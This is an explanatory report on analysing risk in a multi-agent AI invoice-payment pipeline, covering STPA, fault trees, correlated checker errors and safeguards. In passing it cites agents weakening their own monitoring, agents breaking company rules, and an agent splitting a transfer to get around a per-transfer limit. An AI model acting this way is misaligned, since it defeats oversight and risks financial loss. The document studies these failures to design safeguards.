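The fourth step asks why each unsafe action might happen. Each answer is a loss scenario. For "the payer sends money while a hold is in force", one scenario is already on the worksheet as F2, in which the matcher loses the instruction. Another involves no failure by any agent:

1. On 3 March, the matcher reads the supplier's whole email history, finds no hold and writes an accurate note.
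2. The checker compares the amounts properly and approves the invoice, which is due on 31 March.
3. On 10 March, the warehouse reports damaged goods, and the purchasing staff email an instruction to withhold payment.
4. On 31 March, the payer sends the money, as it should for an approved invoice that is due.

The payer's information was correct on 3 March and wrong from 10 March, and no step in the pipeline would have updated it. A better language model would have made the same payment, and so would software without a language model.

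Testing could easily miss this scenario. If the company replays last year's invoices, the mailbox will already contain the late emails. The matcher will find holds it could not have found at the time, and the replay will look safer than the real pipeline. To avoid this, the company would have to hide, for each invoice, every email that arrived after the matcher originally processed it.

A thoughtful FMEA team could have come up with the late hold too. The worksheet would give them little help, though, because they use it to list ways the matcher can fail, and in this scenario the matcher works as designed. The worksheet's remedy for F2 is a field that blocks payment, which may not cover the late hold either. The field works if the purchasing staff fill it in themselves and the software reads it just before paying. If the matcher fills it in from the emails, the field will still be empty on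 31 March.

Loss scenarios also include safe commands that nobody carries out. The clerk might correctly cancel a payment at four o'clock, but the payment still goes out because the bank collected that day's payments at three.

### STPA on AI systems

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent can list events, change them and send email. In the paper's example, a user books a sensitive medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting, as the user wants, but its email to the user's colleagues reveals the reason. The harm comes from combining tools that each work as designed.

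The researchers listed the people affected, what each of them values and how the agent could harm it. From this they derived two requirements. Emails must leave out private information unless the user allows it, and when the agent changes an event, it must promptly notify everyone attending. They then turned the requirements into rules that separate software could enforce on the agent's use of tools.

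To check the rules, Doshi and colleagues described the agent in Alloy, a formal logic language for modelling systems. Alloy's software searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were added, and the agent could still move meetings and notify people. This is good evidence that the rules block the modelled leaks if each piece of data has the right privacy label. The search cannot find hazards that the researchers did not think of, and they left tests on real agents to future work.

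In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied all four steps of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a published safety argument for an AI agent. The analysis identified technical, human and organisational causes of harm, as well as places where feedback was missing. As a demonstration, it traced only four unsafe control actions through to loss scenarios. Nobody checked the results against a real system or a second analysis of the same case, and the original safety argument was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes, and recommends a trial inside an AI company.

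In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a tool that uses language models to write STPA analyses. The hazards they found included model calls that leave no record, reports released with unresolved errors, and text in a system's description that steers the analysis. They derived eight principles for running such a tool and 21 for the analyses it writes.

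They then had language models analyse the tool, and used a keyword search to see which principles appeared in the results. A pair of strong models covered 18 of the 21 and all eight of the others. A weaker pair covered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. The models' instructions already contained all 29 principles, which makes the strong pair's result less impressive. But copying doesn't fully explain the results, because the weaker pair covered more of the eight when its instructions contained no principles (an average of 4.7 over three runs) than when they contained the full list (three).

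An early run suggested that coverage jumped when the models received the full list, but the jump disappeared when the researchers repeated the test under controlled settings. Agreement between the keyword search and a language model's judgement of the same texts was also only modest (kappa = 0.39).

A separate test used 20 requests designed to provoke faults such as invented citations. Adding the 21 principles raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while adding the other eight made no measurable difference. This is fair evidence that explicit rules improve a tool's written analyses, but Tetteh and colleagues did not test whether those analyses prevent accidents.

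### How many hazards each method finds

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) ran an independent comparison, partly because STPA's developers had been involved in the earlier ones. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, they applied FMEA and STPA to a system that brakes a car automatically to avoid a collision, and their results were more mixed.

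FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, for a total of 30 different hazards. Eight came only from FMEA. The paper's diagram shows nine that came only from STPA, but its detailed list shows 11, apparently because two of the STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards.

Only STPA revealed that the car might brake unnecessarily, a hazard that follows directly from asking when a command should not be given. It also gave more detailed causes, especially for late or missing messages. FMEA was the only method to reveal that an attacker might impersonate a measuring device. Neither method revealed any hazard from human error, perhaps because the driver interacts little with the system.

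One person did the FMEA and another did the STPA, so some of the difference in results may come from the analysts. The person who did the STPA also made the first attempt at matching the two lists. Even so, the eight hazards that only FMEA found are a reason not to replace one method with the other. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods produce similar results.

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) found that participants who used STPA were 12% more effective on average than those who used FMEA, but took 22 minutes longer. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied both methods to the development of image-generating AI, and an analysis took 10 to 12 hours with either method.

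Larger projects take much longer. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and catching them at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The result is encouraging, but this estimate was made with hindsight.

### Where STPA falls short

The late hold shows why STPA suits systems whose failure mechanisms nobody fully understands. The company could find this problem from the order of events and the paths information takes, without knowing how the matcher's language model works. STPA is less informative about F1. It identifies a wrong amount in the record as a possible cause of an improper payment, but it cannot show why the reader invents amounts or how often.

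STPA also has no step for ranking its results, and the list grows quickly. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that 20 control actions can lead to 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. At the same ratios, the invoice company's eight control actions could lead to 32 unsafe control actions and 128 loss scenarios. Language models can draft these entries, but two earlier studies cited in the paper found that about half or less of such output was correct.

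Analysts can still set priorities by working on the worst losses first, because every scenario traces back to a loss. To rank two scenarios that lead to the same loss, the company needs to count how often each one happens. Suppose it compares the dates of its emails and payments and finds six late holds in a month. If the clerk catches 40% of them and each of the others costs $50,000, as in the audit of F2, the expected loss is $180,000 (6 × 0.6 × $50,000). That is more than the $150,000 for F2, the most expensive failure on the worksheet.

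The results also depend on the diagram. If the company had drawn only its four agents and left out the purchasing staff, nobody would have asked what happens to a hold placed after the matcher has finished. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that a more detailed model of the control structure revealed hazards that standard STPA missed, but added time and complexity. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe action provably complete, but that claim covers only the ways a listed action can be unsafe, so actions missing from the diagram are not analyzed.

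Different analysts can therefore produce very different lists. When Tetteh and colleagues had five language models analyse the same three conventional systems, the average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 to 183 across models. Because the tool made every model consider all four types for each action, the difference must come from which controllers and actions each model included and which entries it marked as not applicable.

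Agents that choose their own steps make the diagram harder to draw. The payer has one tool, so its control actions are easy to list. If the matcher had a web browser, an email account and access to the pipeline's settings, the list would have no clear end. Doshi and colleagues restrict their method to agents with a specific task, because precise safety requirements are difficult to state for a general-purpose agent. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives analysts prompts for connecting particular features of AI to ways of losing control, but someone still has to decide what the agent can do.

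An agent may also act on the controls above it. In the OpenAI cases where agents weakened their own monitoring, a diagram based on the agents' assigned tasks would have shown the monitor overseeing the agent, but no command from the agent to the monitor. The invoice company can reduce this problem by basing its diagram on each agent's permissions rather than its instructions. If the matcher can change the threshold for human approval, the diagram should include that action so the analyst can ask when it would be unsafe.

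## Can the risk of the whole pipeline be calculated?

The invoice company can calculate a total risk for its pipeline, but the total covers only the failures on its list, and it can be far too low if the calculation treats the agents' errors as independent. Engineers call this kind of calculation probabilistic risk assessment. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, give the usual definition of total risk:

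R = Σ *fᵢcᵢ*

Here *fᵢ* is the number of times a year that event *i* happens, *cᵢ* is the loss each time, and the sum runs over all possible adverse events.

By the audit's figures, invented amounts (F1) cost the company $8,000 a month, lost instructions (F2) cost $150,000, and unverified approvals (F3) cost $35,000. Late holds, which arrive after the matcher has finished, add $180,000. The total is $373,000 a month, or about $4.5 million a year.

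Average losses add up this way even when the failures are related. Relations between failures matter when the company works out how often an error gets past several checks, or how much it could lose in a bad month. It found the frequencies above by counting, but it can't do that for very rare events or for changes it hasn't made yet, such as adding a second checker. It has to calculate those frequencies from ones it already knows.

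### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

Three standard methods do this, and each requires different information from the analyst.

| Method | Starting point | What the analyst must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | One unwanted outcome, traced back to its causes | Every combination of failures that leads to the outcome, a probability for each failure, and any causes they share |
| Event tree | One initial error, followed forward | The safeguards in order, and the chance that each one fails given what has already happened |
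| Bayesian network | A diagram of which conditions affect which | A probability for each condition under every combination of the conditions that affect it |

Suppose the matcher pairs an invoice with the wrong purchase order in 1% of cases, or 100 a month. A fault tree for "the company pays against the wrong order" has an AND gate, because the payment goes wrong only if the matcher makes the mistake and the checker misses it. The analyst multiplies the chance of the mistake by the chance that the checker misses a mistake of that kind. An OR gate applies when either of two failures is enough. If the failures are independent and have probabilities *p* and *q*, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

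A fault tree also helps to identify minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the outcome (Touzet, Papadatos et al., *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, 2025). A cut set with only one failure deserves attention first, because no safeguard prevents that failure from causing the outcome.

An event tree would start from the 100 wrong pairings. If the checker catches 90 of them and the clerk catches 4 of the other 10, the company makes 6 wrong payments. If suppliers return the money in 3 cases, the other 3 end in a loss. The clerk's catch rate has to be estimated from errors that the checker missed, which may be harder to spot than errors in general.

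A Bayesian network can include a condition that affects several agents at once, such as a supplier's layout that the model tends to misread. An analyst can also use the network to work backwards from an error to its most likely cause. But a condition with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 probabilities, and few companies could measure that many.

### One cause that defeats two agents

When a clerk plants wrong pairings as a test, the checker misses 10% of them. If it also misses 10% of the matcher's own mistakes, 10 of the 100 slip through each month, which is 0.1% of all invoices.

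Suppose that every agent built on the same model would miss the same 20% of the matcher's mistakes, perhaps because the model confuses two similar order numbers. The checker then misses all 20 of those and 8 of the other 80, for a total of 28 a month, or 0.28% of invoices. The 20 shared mistakes are common-cause failures, in which several components fail together for the same reason.

| Identical checkers | Wrong pairings that slip through if misses are independent | If 20% of mistakes fool every agent |
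|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| One | 10 | 28 |
| Two | 1 | 20.8 |
| Three | 0.1 | 20.1 |

If the checkers failed independently, adding a second identical one would reduce the rate to 0.01%. With the shared weakness, it reduces the rate only to about 0.21%, and adding more copies cannot bring it below 0.2%. In the fault tree, a mistake that every agent misses is a cut set with a single member.

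Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, derives the general rule. If α is the chance that a checker accepts a particular wrong answer, the share of errors that survives *k* checks is the average of α*ᵏ* over all errors. The independence calculation instead raises the average α to the power *k*, which gives a smaller number whenever some errors are harder to catch than others. For the wrong pairings, the share that survives is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1*ᵏ*.

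Later checks catch fewer mistakes because only the mistakes that earlier checks missed are left to catch. After one check, 20 of the 28 remaining mistakes (71%) are of the kind that every agent misses. After two checks, the share is 96%.

Correlation between checks can make the error rate much higher than an independence calculation predicts, even when every error can be caught. Han works through a case in which half of all answers start out wrong, a checker misses 30% of errors on average, and two verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, the independence calculation predicts that 0.24% of accepted answers are wrong, but accounting for the correlation gives 4.7%. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, so it describes the effect of correlation but doesn't establish how much correlation real pipelines have.

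The company's 10% miss rate came from testing the checker on planted errors. If it had used the matcher's own mistakes, as Han recommends, it would have found a miss rate of 28% and correctly predicted the effect of one checker. It could still get the effect of two checkers wrong by squaring 28%, which gives about 8 invoices a month instead of 21.

Running the checker twice on each of the matcher's mistakes would expose the problem, because both runs would miss 20.8% of them. The lower limit is harder to estimate, since a sixth run might catch a mistake that five runs miss.

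### How often do models make the same mistake?

The 20% in the example is invented, but there is good evidence that different language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company.

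Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Kohli calculates that the panel carried about as much information as two independent votes. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Kohli found a similar result when the models had to choose the better of two responses.

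Buying the checker from another supplier seems an obvious remedy, but it may help less than the correlation suggests. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for the chance that two models accept the same false claim:

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models are wrong on the same 0.5% of false claims if their errors are independent, and on the same 5% if the more accurate model errs only where the other does.

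Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal state. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the invoice company would learn far more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

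Some evidence points to greater diversity among the strongest models. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three commercial models that checked whether other agents' work met a list of requirements. Their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding. These low overlaps are encouraging, but they don't prove that the errors are independent. Two checkers that each err independently on 20% of items would both be wrong on only 11% of the items that at least one of them gets wrong.

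Correlations between pairs also can't determine how often a larger group fails together. For example, three checkers might review the same four faulty invoices. In one case, each pair misses a different invoice and all three catch the fourth. In another, all three miss the first invoice, and each misses a different one of the other three on its own. Every checker misses two invoices in both cases, and every pair misses one together, but an invoice gets past all three only in the second case.

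*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports such a discrepancy among 67 language models. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. A few faulty answer keys could also contribute to the discrepancy, because they would make every model appear wrong on those problems.

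Agents can also fail together because they read the same faulty data. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, had agents propose changes to simulated computer systems. Some proposals were unsafe because the agent had read outdated information. When two different models checked the proposals against the same outdated source, both approved 62.9% of the unsafe ones. When one model used an independent source, both approved 22.9%. Across the experiment, changing the source lowered unsafe approvals by 41 percentage points, and changing the model lowered them by 11.

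The size of that difference reflects the experiment's deliberate use of many outdated sources. The checkers were small models, and the effect did not appear in a separate test on financial documents. The mechanism is still directly relevant to the invoice pipeline, because a checker from another supplier would rely on the same note from the matcher.

A company without its own measurements needs a cautious starting assumption. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) treats checkers from the same model family as highly or even completely correlated until test results justify a lower figure. In the worst case, the second checker catches none of the wrong pairings that the first one missed, and the rate stays at 0.28%.

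### Do more agents multiply errors?

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central coordinator limits the amplification to 4.4 times. These frequently quoted figures appear to offer a ready-made multiplier for pipeline errors. The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. It covered 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement, with a similar computing budget for each arrangement.

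| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to one agent | Reported amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, answers joined without checking | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate with one another | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus direct contact between agents | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

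The reported 17-fold amplification is an estimate, taken from records of the runs, of the extra work caused by coordination failures. Teams could not have given 17 times as many wrong answers, because a single agent already failed on 53.4% of tasks. Kim, Gu and colleagues put the ratio of team to single-agent task failures at about 1.1 to 1.3, and the average success rates imply ratios from 0.98 to 1.18. After they controlled for other features of the teams, the amplification factor did not significantly predict performance (*p* = 0.658).

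*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) likewise warns against using the factors directly in a model of failure probability. If the invoice company multiplied its 0.4% rate of invented amounts by 17.2, it would have no justification for the resulting prediction of almost 700 wrong records a month.

The effect of a team also depended heavily on the task. With a central coordinator, success on financial analysis was 81% higher than for one agent, because the agents could study different documents at the same time. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, independent agents did 70% worse. An average over such different tasks is a poor predictor of results on invoices, so the company would have to compare arrangements on its own work.

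### Estimating risk before the agents interact

*Before Agents Speak*, a paper from July 2026, describes a method called HalluProp that estimates each agent's risk of hallucination before the agents exchange any messages. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agents Speak*, base it on the noisy-OR rule, which greatly reduces the number of probabilities a Bayesian network needs. The rule assumes that each possible cause acts independently and that any one of them is enough to produce the error. For agent *i*,

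*hᵢ* = 1 − (1 − *πᵢ*) ∏ (1 − *tⱼᵢhⱼ*)

Here *πᵢ* is agent *i*'s own risk of hallucinating, *hⱼ* is the final risk of agent *j*, and *tⱼᵢ* is the chance that an error passes from *j* to *i*. The product includes every agent *j* that sends messages to *i*.

Suppose the checker's own risk is 1%. It receives information from the matcher, whose risk is 2%, and the reader, whose risk is 0.4%, and each passes on half of its errors. The checker's final risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.998, or about 2.2%. If agents send messages in both directions, the software repeats the calculation until the results settle.

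HalluProp estimates an agent's own risk by comparing its role description with the question. It estimates the chance that one agent will pass an error to another from the two agents' roles and the number of connections each has. Lin and colleagues trained it on records of which agents had answered correctly, then tested it on general knowledge, mathematics and medical questions. Given one agent that hallucinated and one that didn't, the method ranked the first as riskier 84.6% of the time on average.

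They also used the rankings to choose which agent to intervene on. Blocking the riskiest agent's outgoing messages gave an accuracy of 63.6%, close to the 63.5% of the best method that waits for the agents to answer. Giving that agent a more cautious role raised accuracy to 67.6%. The paper does not report the accuracy when a randomly chosen agent gets the cautious role, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from picking the riskiest agent.

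These results help rank agents by risk, but they don't supply the frequencies needed to calculate a total. The ranking would be the same if every estimated risk were ten times too high. The test also used models that are now old, and it included roles that the researchers had deliberately made vague or misleading, which may be easier to identify than a weakness in a well-described agent. The invoice company's agents have fixed roles, so the method would have less information to use.

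For an AND gate, assuming independence when there is a shared cause makes the risk look too low, as it did with the two checkers. For noisy-OR, the same assumption can make the risk look too high. If the reader and the matcher both pass on the same wrong amount, the formula counts two separate chances of misleading the checker when there may be only one. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) uses a similar formula to model how a planted error spreads, on the view that an agent is more likely to adopt an error it receives from several others. The company can test whether repetition has that effect in a particular pipeline.

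### Expert estimates and the uncertainty in the total

When nobody has measured a rate, the company can ask experts to estimate it through structured elicitation, which is more demanding than the discussion behind an FMEA rating. The company defines a quantity that someone could in principle count, such as the share of the matcher's mistakes that would fool every agent on the same model. Each expert privately gives a low, a central and a high estimate, with reasons. In the Delphi method, the experts then see one another's anonymized answers and may revise their own. Touzet and colleagues also recommend varied panels and training in calibration.

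Suppose the experts' central estimate of the shared fraction is 20%, with a range from 5% to 50%. The company should carry the whole range through to the result.

| Share of mistakes that fool every agent | Slip past one checker each month | Slip past two | Prevented by the second checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5 | 6.0 | 8.6 |
| 20% | 28.0 | 20.8 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 55.0 | 50.5 | 4.5 |

The number of wrong pairings that both checkers miss is uncertain by a factor of eight, but the benefit of the second checker varies by less than a factor of two. If each wrong pairing costs $1,000 and the second checker costs $2,000 a month, the second checker is worth buying across the whole range of estimates. A calculation can therefore support a choice between two designs even when its estimate of the total is poor.

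When several inputs are uncertain, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. Software draws a value for each input from its range, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty in the total. If two inputs depend on the same unknown, such as how often the model misreads a layout, the software has to draw their values jointly. Otherwise high values of one will tend to cancel low values of the other, and the total will look more certain than it is.

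Even if the rates were known exactly, the company's losses would vary from month to month by chance. If each missed failure happens independently and costs the average amount, the monthly total of $373,000 has a standard deviation of about $129,000. Most of that variation comes from F2 and late holds, where each additional missed case adds $50,000. The rates were also estimated from a single month, so the estimate of the long-run average has a further uncertainty of about the same size. A software fault that hid a week of emails would cause many losses at once and make the month much worse than this calculation suggests.

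New data can gradually replace the experts' judgement through Bayesian updating. Suppose the experts expect the checker to miss 20% of the matcher's mistakes, and the company counts this estimate as 10 observations, including 2 misses. The company then tests the checker on 25 real mistakes, and it misses 7. The updated estimate is (2 + 7)/(10 + 25), or about 26%. After several hundred tests, the experts' estimate would hardly affect the result.

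### Is it worth putting a number on the risk?

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, argue that developers of advanced AI should describe detailed paths from hazard to harm and quantify them where possible. With numbers, decision-makers can compare scenarios, weigh risks against benefits, and see which step of a scenario most needs a safeguard and which uncertain input most needs research. Numbers also let analysts state how confident they are and correct an estimate when new data contradict it.

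They do not claim that numerical estimates are necessarily more accurate than verbal ones, and they warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. They also criticise developers who measure what a model can do without estimating the harm that could follow.

Gutfraind and Bier object that summing frequency times consequence requires a list of all possible events, which nobody has for systems built on language models. They consider the method impractical for them, especially when an attacker can adapt. They recommend measures that work without probabilities, such as designs that fail safely. But they accept that estimates become more useful as data accumulate, and may then lead to cheaper ways of reducing risk.

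Quantifying risk is easier to justify for ordinary payment errors. The invoice company can list the ways a payment request can be wrong, so it can count wrong payments and estimate their cost without a complete list of causes. Data on the common errors also accumulate quickly.

Gutfraind and Bier's objection is right about attackers. A fraudster who discovers which invoices the checker approves will send more of them, so last year's frequency is a poor guide to next year's. Touzet and colleagues make the same point about phishing, where an attacker learns from each failed attempt. The objection also holds for an agent that changes its own controls and for harm that involves no payment. Experts could estimate the probability of any of these, but the company would have little data to correct their estimates.

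Every event in the sum is a loss, so leaving one out can only make the total too low. If the company can tolerate losses of $100,000 a month, an estimate of $373,000 is a strong reason to change the pipeline, even after allowing for chance. The same estimate wouldn't be enough to accept the pipeline if the company could tolerate $700,000, because the failures missing from the list could cost more than the difference.

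## Which safeguards work when the cause of a failure is unknown?

Some safeguards act on the cause of a failure, while others limit the harm whatever the cause. The invoice company could improve the matcher's retrieval so that it finds the email about damaged goods, but this helps only if the instruction gets lost because emails are missing. The company could also make the payment tool refuse any invoice on hold. This works even if nobody learns why the instruction gets lost, provided the tool has an accurate record of holds.

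| Failure | Acts on a suspected cause | Limits harm whatever the cause |
|---|---|---|
| F1: invented amount | An "unreadable" option on the reader's form | A limit on payments that no person has approved |
| F2: lost instruction | Retrieval of the supplier's whole email history | A database of holds that the payment tool reads before paying |
| F3: unverified approval | A prompt telling the checker to redo the comparison | Ordinary code that compares the invoice with the order |
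| Late hold | A second run of the matcher just before payment | The same database, and a delay during which staff can cancel |

### Prompts and other repairs to the cause

Changing a prompt is the easiest repair, and it often helps. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) tested five models on 60 office tasks in which an ordinary request would break a company rule. In one, a folder of documents for a new engineer also contained a file restricted to HR and management. The agents broke the rule in 95.3% of runs. When the prompt included the company's general rules, the figure fell to 40.7%, but it ranged from 25% to 85% across models. The prompt also told the agents to be proactive and not ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised all these rates.

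Telling agents to ask first has a similar effect. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a prompt that told three models to stop and ask before changing anything outside the system or anything the user had not named. Unwanted side effects fell by 52–71% but still occurred in 5–12% of tasks, and the task completion rate fell by 13–17 percentage points.

Such repairs are worth making because they leave fewer errors for later safeguards to stop. Naming one agent as the safety lead is another such repair, and it helped in the sepsis experiment. But the company can't predict how well a prompt will work in its own pipeline.

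### Holds that the payment tool must check

If purchasing staff enter holds in a database and the payment tool checks that database just before paying, F2 no longer depends on what is in the matcher's context window. The same check also catches late holds.

The database introduces new errors, because purchasing staff may enter a hold against the wrong invoice or forget to enter it. A hold on the wrong invoice lets the disputed payment through and may delay one that the company owes. By the earlier figures, five lost instructions and six late holds cost $330,000 a month. If staff place 50 holds a month and get one wrong, the expected loss is $30,000, assuming the clerk still catches 40% of such payments and each one missed costs $50,000. Leaving aside the cost of delayed payments, the database reduces losses if staff get fewer than 11 holds a month wrong.

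Wu and Gong tested a more general version of this safeguard. Their software, Sentinel, keeps a record of an organisation's people, documents and rules, works out what each proposed action would change, and blocks actions that would break a rule. It caught 267 of 304 violations and raised five false alarms in about 600 runs. The researchers had made sure the records were complete. In a separate simulation that started from perfect detection, deleting a random tenth of the records reduced the average detection rate to 87%. Removing only the best-connected outside contact reduced it by 23 percentage points. The invoice company should therefore take the most care over the records of the suppliers it deals with most.

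The tool's response when it can't find an answer also matters. A tool that treats "not found" as "no hold" would pay the invoice. A fail-safe system goes into a safe state when something goes wrong. Here, the tool would refuse to pay and refer the invoice to a person if the database were offline or the invoice number matched nothing. The supplier might then get its money late, but the company can repair that more easily than a payment to a bankrupt firm.

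*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a similar fault in a check meant to catch invented legal citations. The check built its search from a list of genuine citations, so it never examined an invented case attributed to a law report series missing from that list.

### Caps on single payments and on the total

If the finance manager sets the threshold for human approval at $10,000 and the payment tool enforces it, the company cannot lose more than $10,000 on any unattended payment, whether the cause is F1, F2 or an unlisted failure. The company can be sure of this without knowing any failure rate.

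The audit suggests that the cap would matter. Three F2 failures got past the checks and cost $150,000 in total. At most two of them can have been payments of $10,000 or less, so at least $130,000 of the loss must have come from payments that a person would now have to approve.

A cap on each payment does little to limit the monthly total, since 10,000 unattended payments of $10,000 would come to $100 million. An agent may also split a large payment into smaller ones. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two older open models access to a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting. In one example, an agent asked to move $2,000 made two transfers of $1,000. Without the payment tool, the model refused the same request because it exceeded the limit.

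Capping the total requires software that tracks every payment. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes software that records each payee and maximum amount in a ledger before it requests the payment from the provider. The software never removes or lowers an entry, so a payment still in progress counts against the budget. When it retries a payment, it reuses the same identifier, which can also prevent a double payment after a timeout if the provider recognises the repeat. If the invoice company's unattended payments normally total $400,000 a day, a daily budget of $500,000 would limit the damage on the worst day and seldom delay ordinary payments.

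A limit protects the company only if software enforces it and the agents cannot change it. Bhardwaj and colleagues examined their own system and found six cases where a limit was written down but nothing enforced it. The invoice company can check its limit by trying to send $10,001 to a test account through the payment tool.

The company should also count the requests that its software blocks. In scenarios that required arithmetic, one model Yu and colleagues tested attempted prohibited transfers 82% of the time when the software was blocking them. A company that looked only at completed payments would miss these attempts and have no warning of what might happen if the block failed.

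### Voting and the Six Sigma Agent

Running a step several times and taking a vote may look like another safeguard that works whatever the cause. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, say that their voting system reduces errors to 3.4 per million actions, a target that comes from manufacturing. Their method has four steps:

1. A planner splits the task into small actions, each with one correct answer.
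2. Inexpensive models from different companies carry out each action five times in parallel.
3. Software groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as one answer.
4. If the largest group has at least 60% of the votes, a model picks the best answer from it. Otherwise the software adds four runs at a time, up to 13.

In one case study, the system compared an invoice for $47,832.15 with a contract. After one of the five runs added a column incorrectly, the system expanded the vote to nine runs, and the correct total won eight to one. The system found an overcharge of $234.18.

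The claimed reliability comes from the binomial formula. If *n* runs fail independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least half of them are wrong, for odd *n*, is

P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. With an error rate of 5%, five runs give a wrong majority about 0.12% of the time.

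The paper presents the 3.4 errors per million as an experimental result, but according to an appendix, the error figures follow directly from this formula. The paper doesn't give the number of actions tested. Showing such a low rate by testing would take almost 900,000 trials without an error.

The figure of 3.4 errors per million also doesn't match the formula or the procedure. For 13 runs with a 5% error rate, the formula gives about 1 error per million, while 3.4 is the manufacturing target. Under the procedure, the vote ends when 60% of the answers match, so three matching wrong answers out of five end it before the system adds runs that might have corrected them.

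The independence assumption is an even bigger problem. Patel and colleagues report that using different model families lowers the correlation between errors to about 0.08. They give a formula for correlated errors, ρ*p* + (1 − ρ)P, where ρ is the correlation. With their own figures, the formula gives about 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the headline result. They say that the design can tolerate a correlation of up to about 0.99, but for 13 runs the formula gives a limit of about 0.00005. They acknowledge that voting can't correct an error that all the agents share.

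Measured results from other voting systems are much more modest. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Choosing models for their diversity helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen this way with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but the largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions, and on that benchmark they also left more questions unanswered.

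Like running the reader twice, voting can correct only errors that vary from run to run. The invoice company would also do better to refer disagreements to a person than to settle them by majority vote.

Another option is to let either of two checks block a payment. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding a model's judgement to a code check in this way cannot let more errors through, even if the two checks make related mistakes. It can, however, block more correct payments.

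### How much do human reviewers catch?

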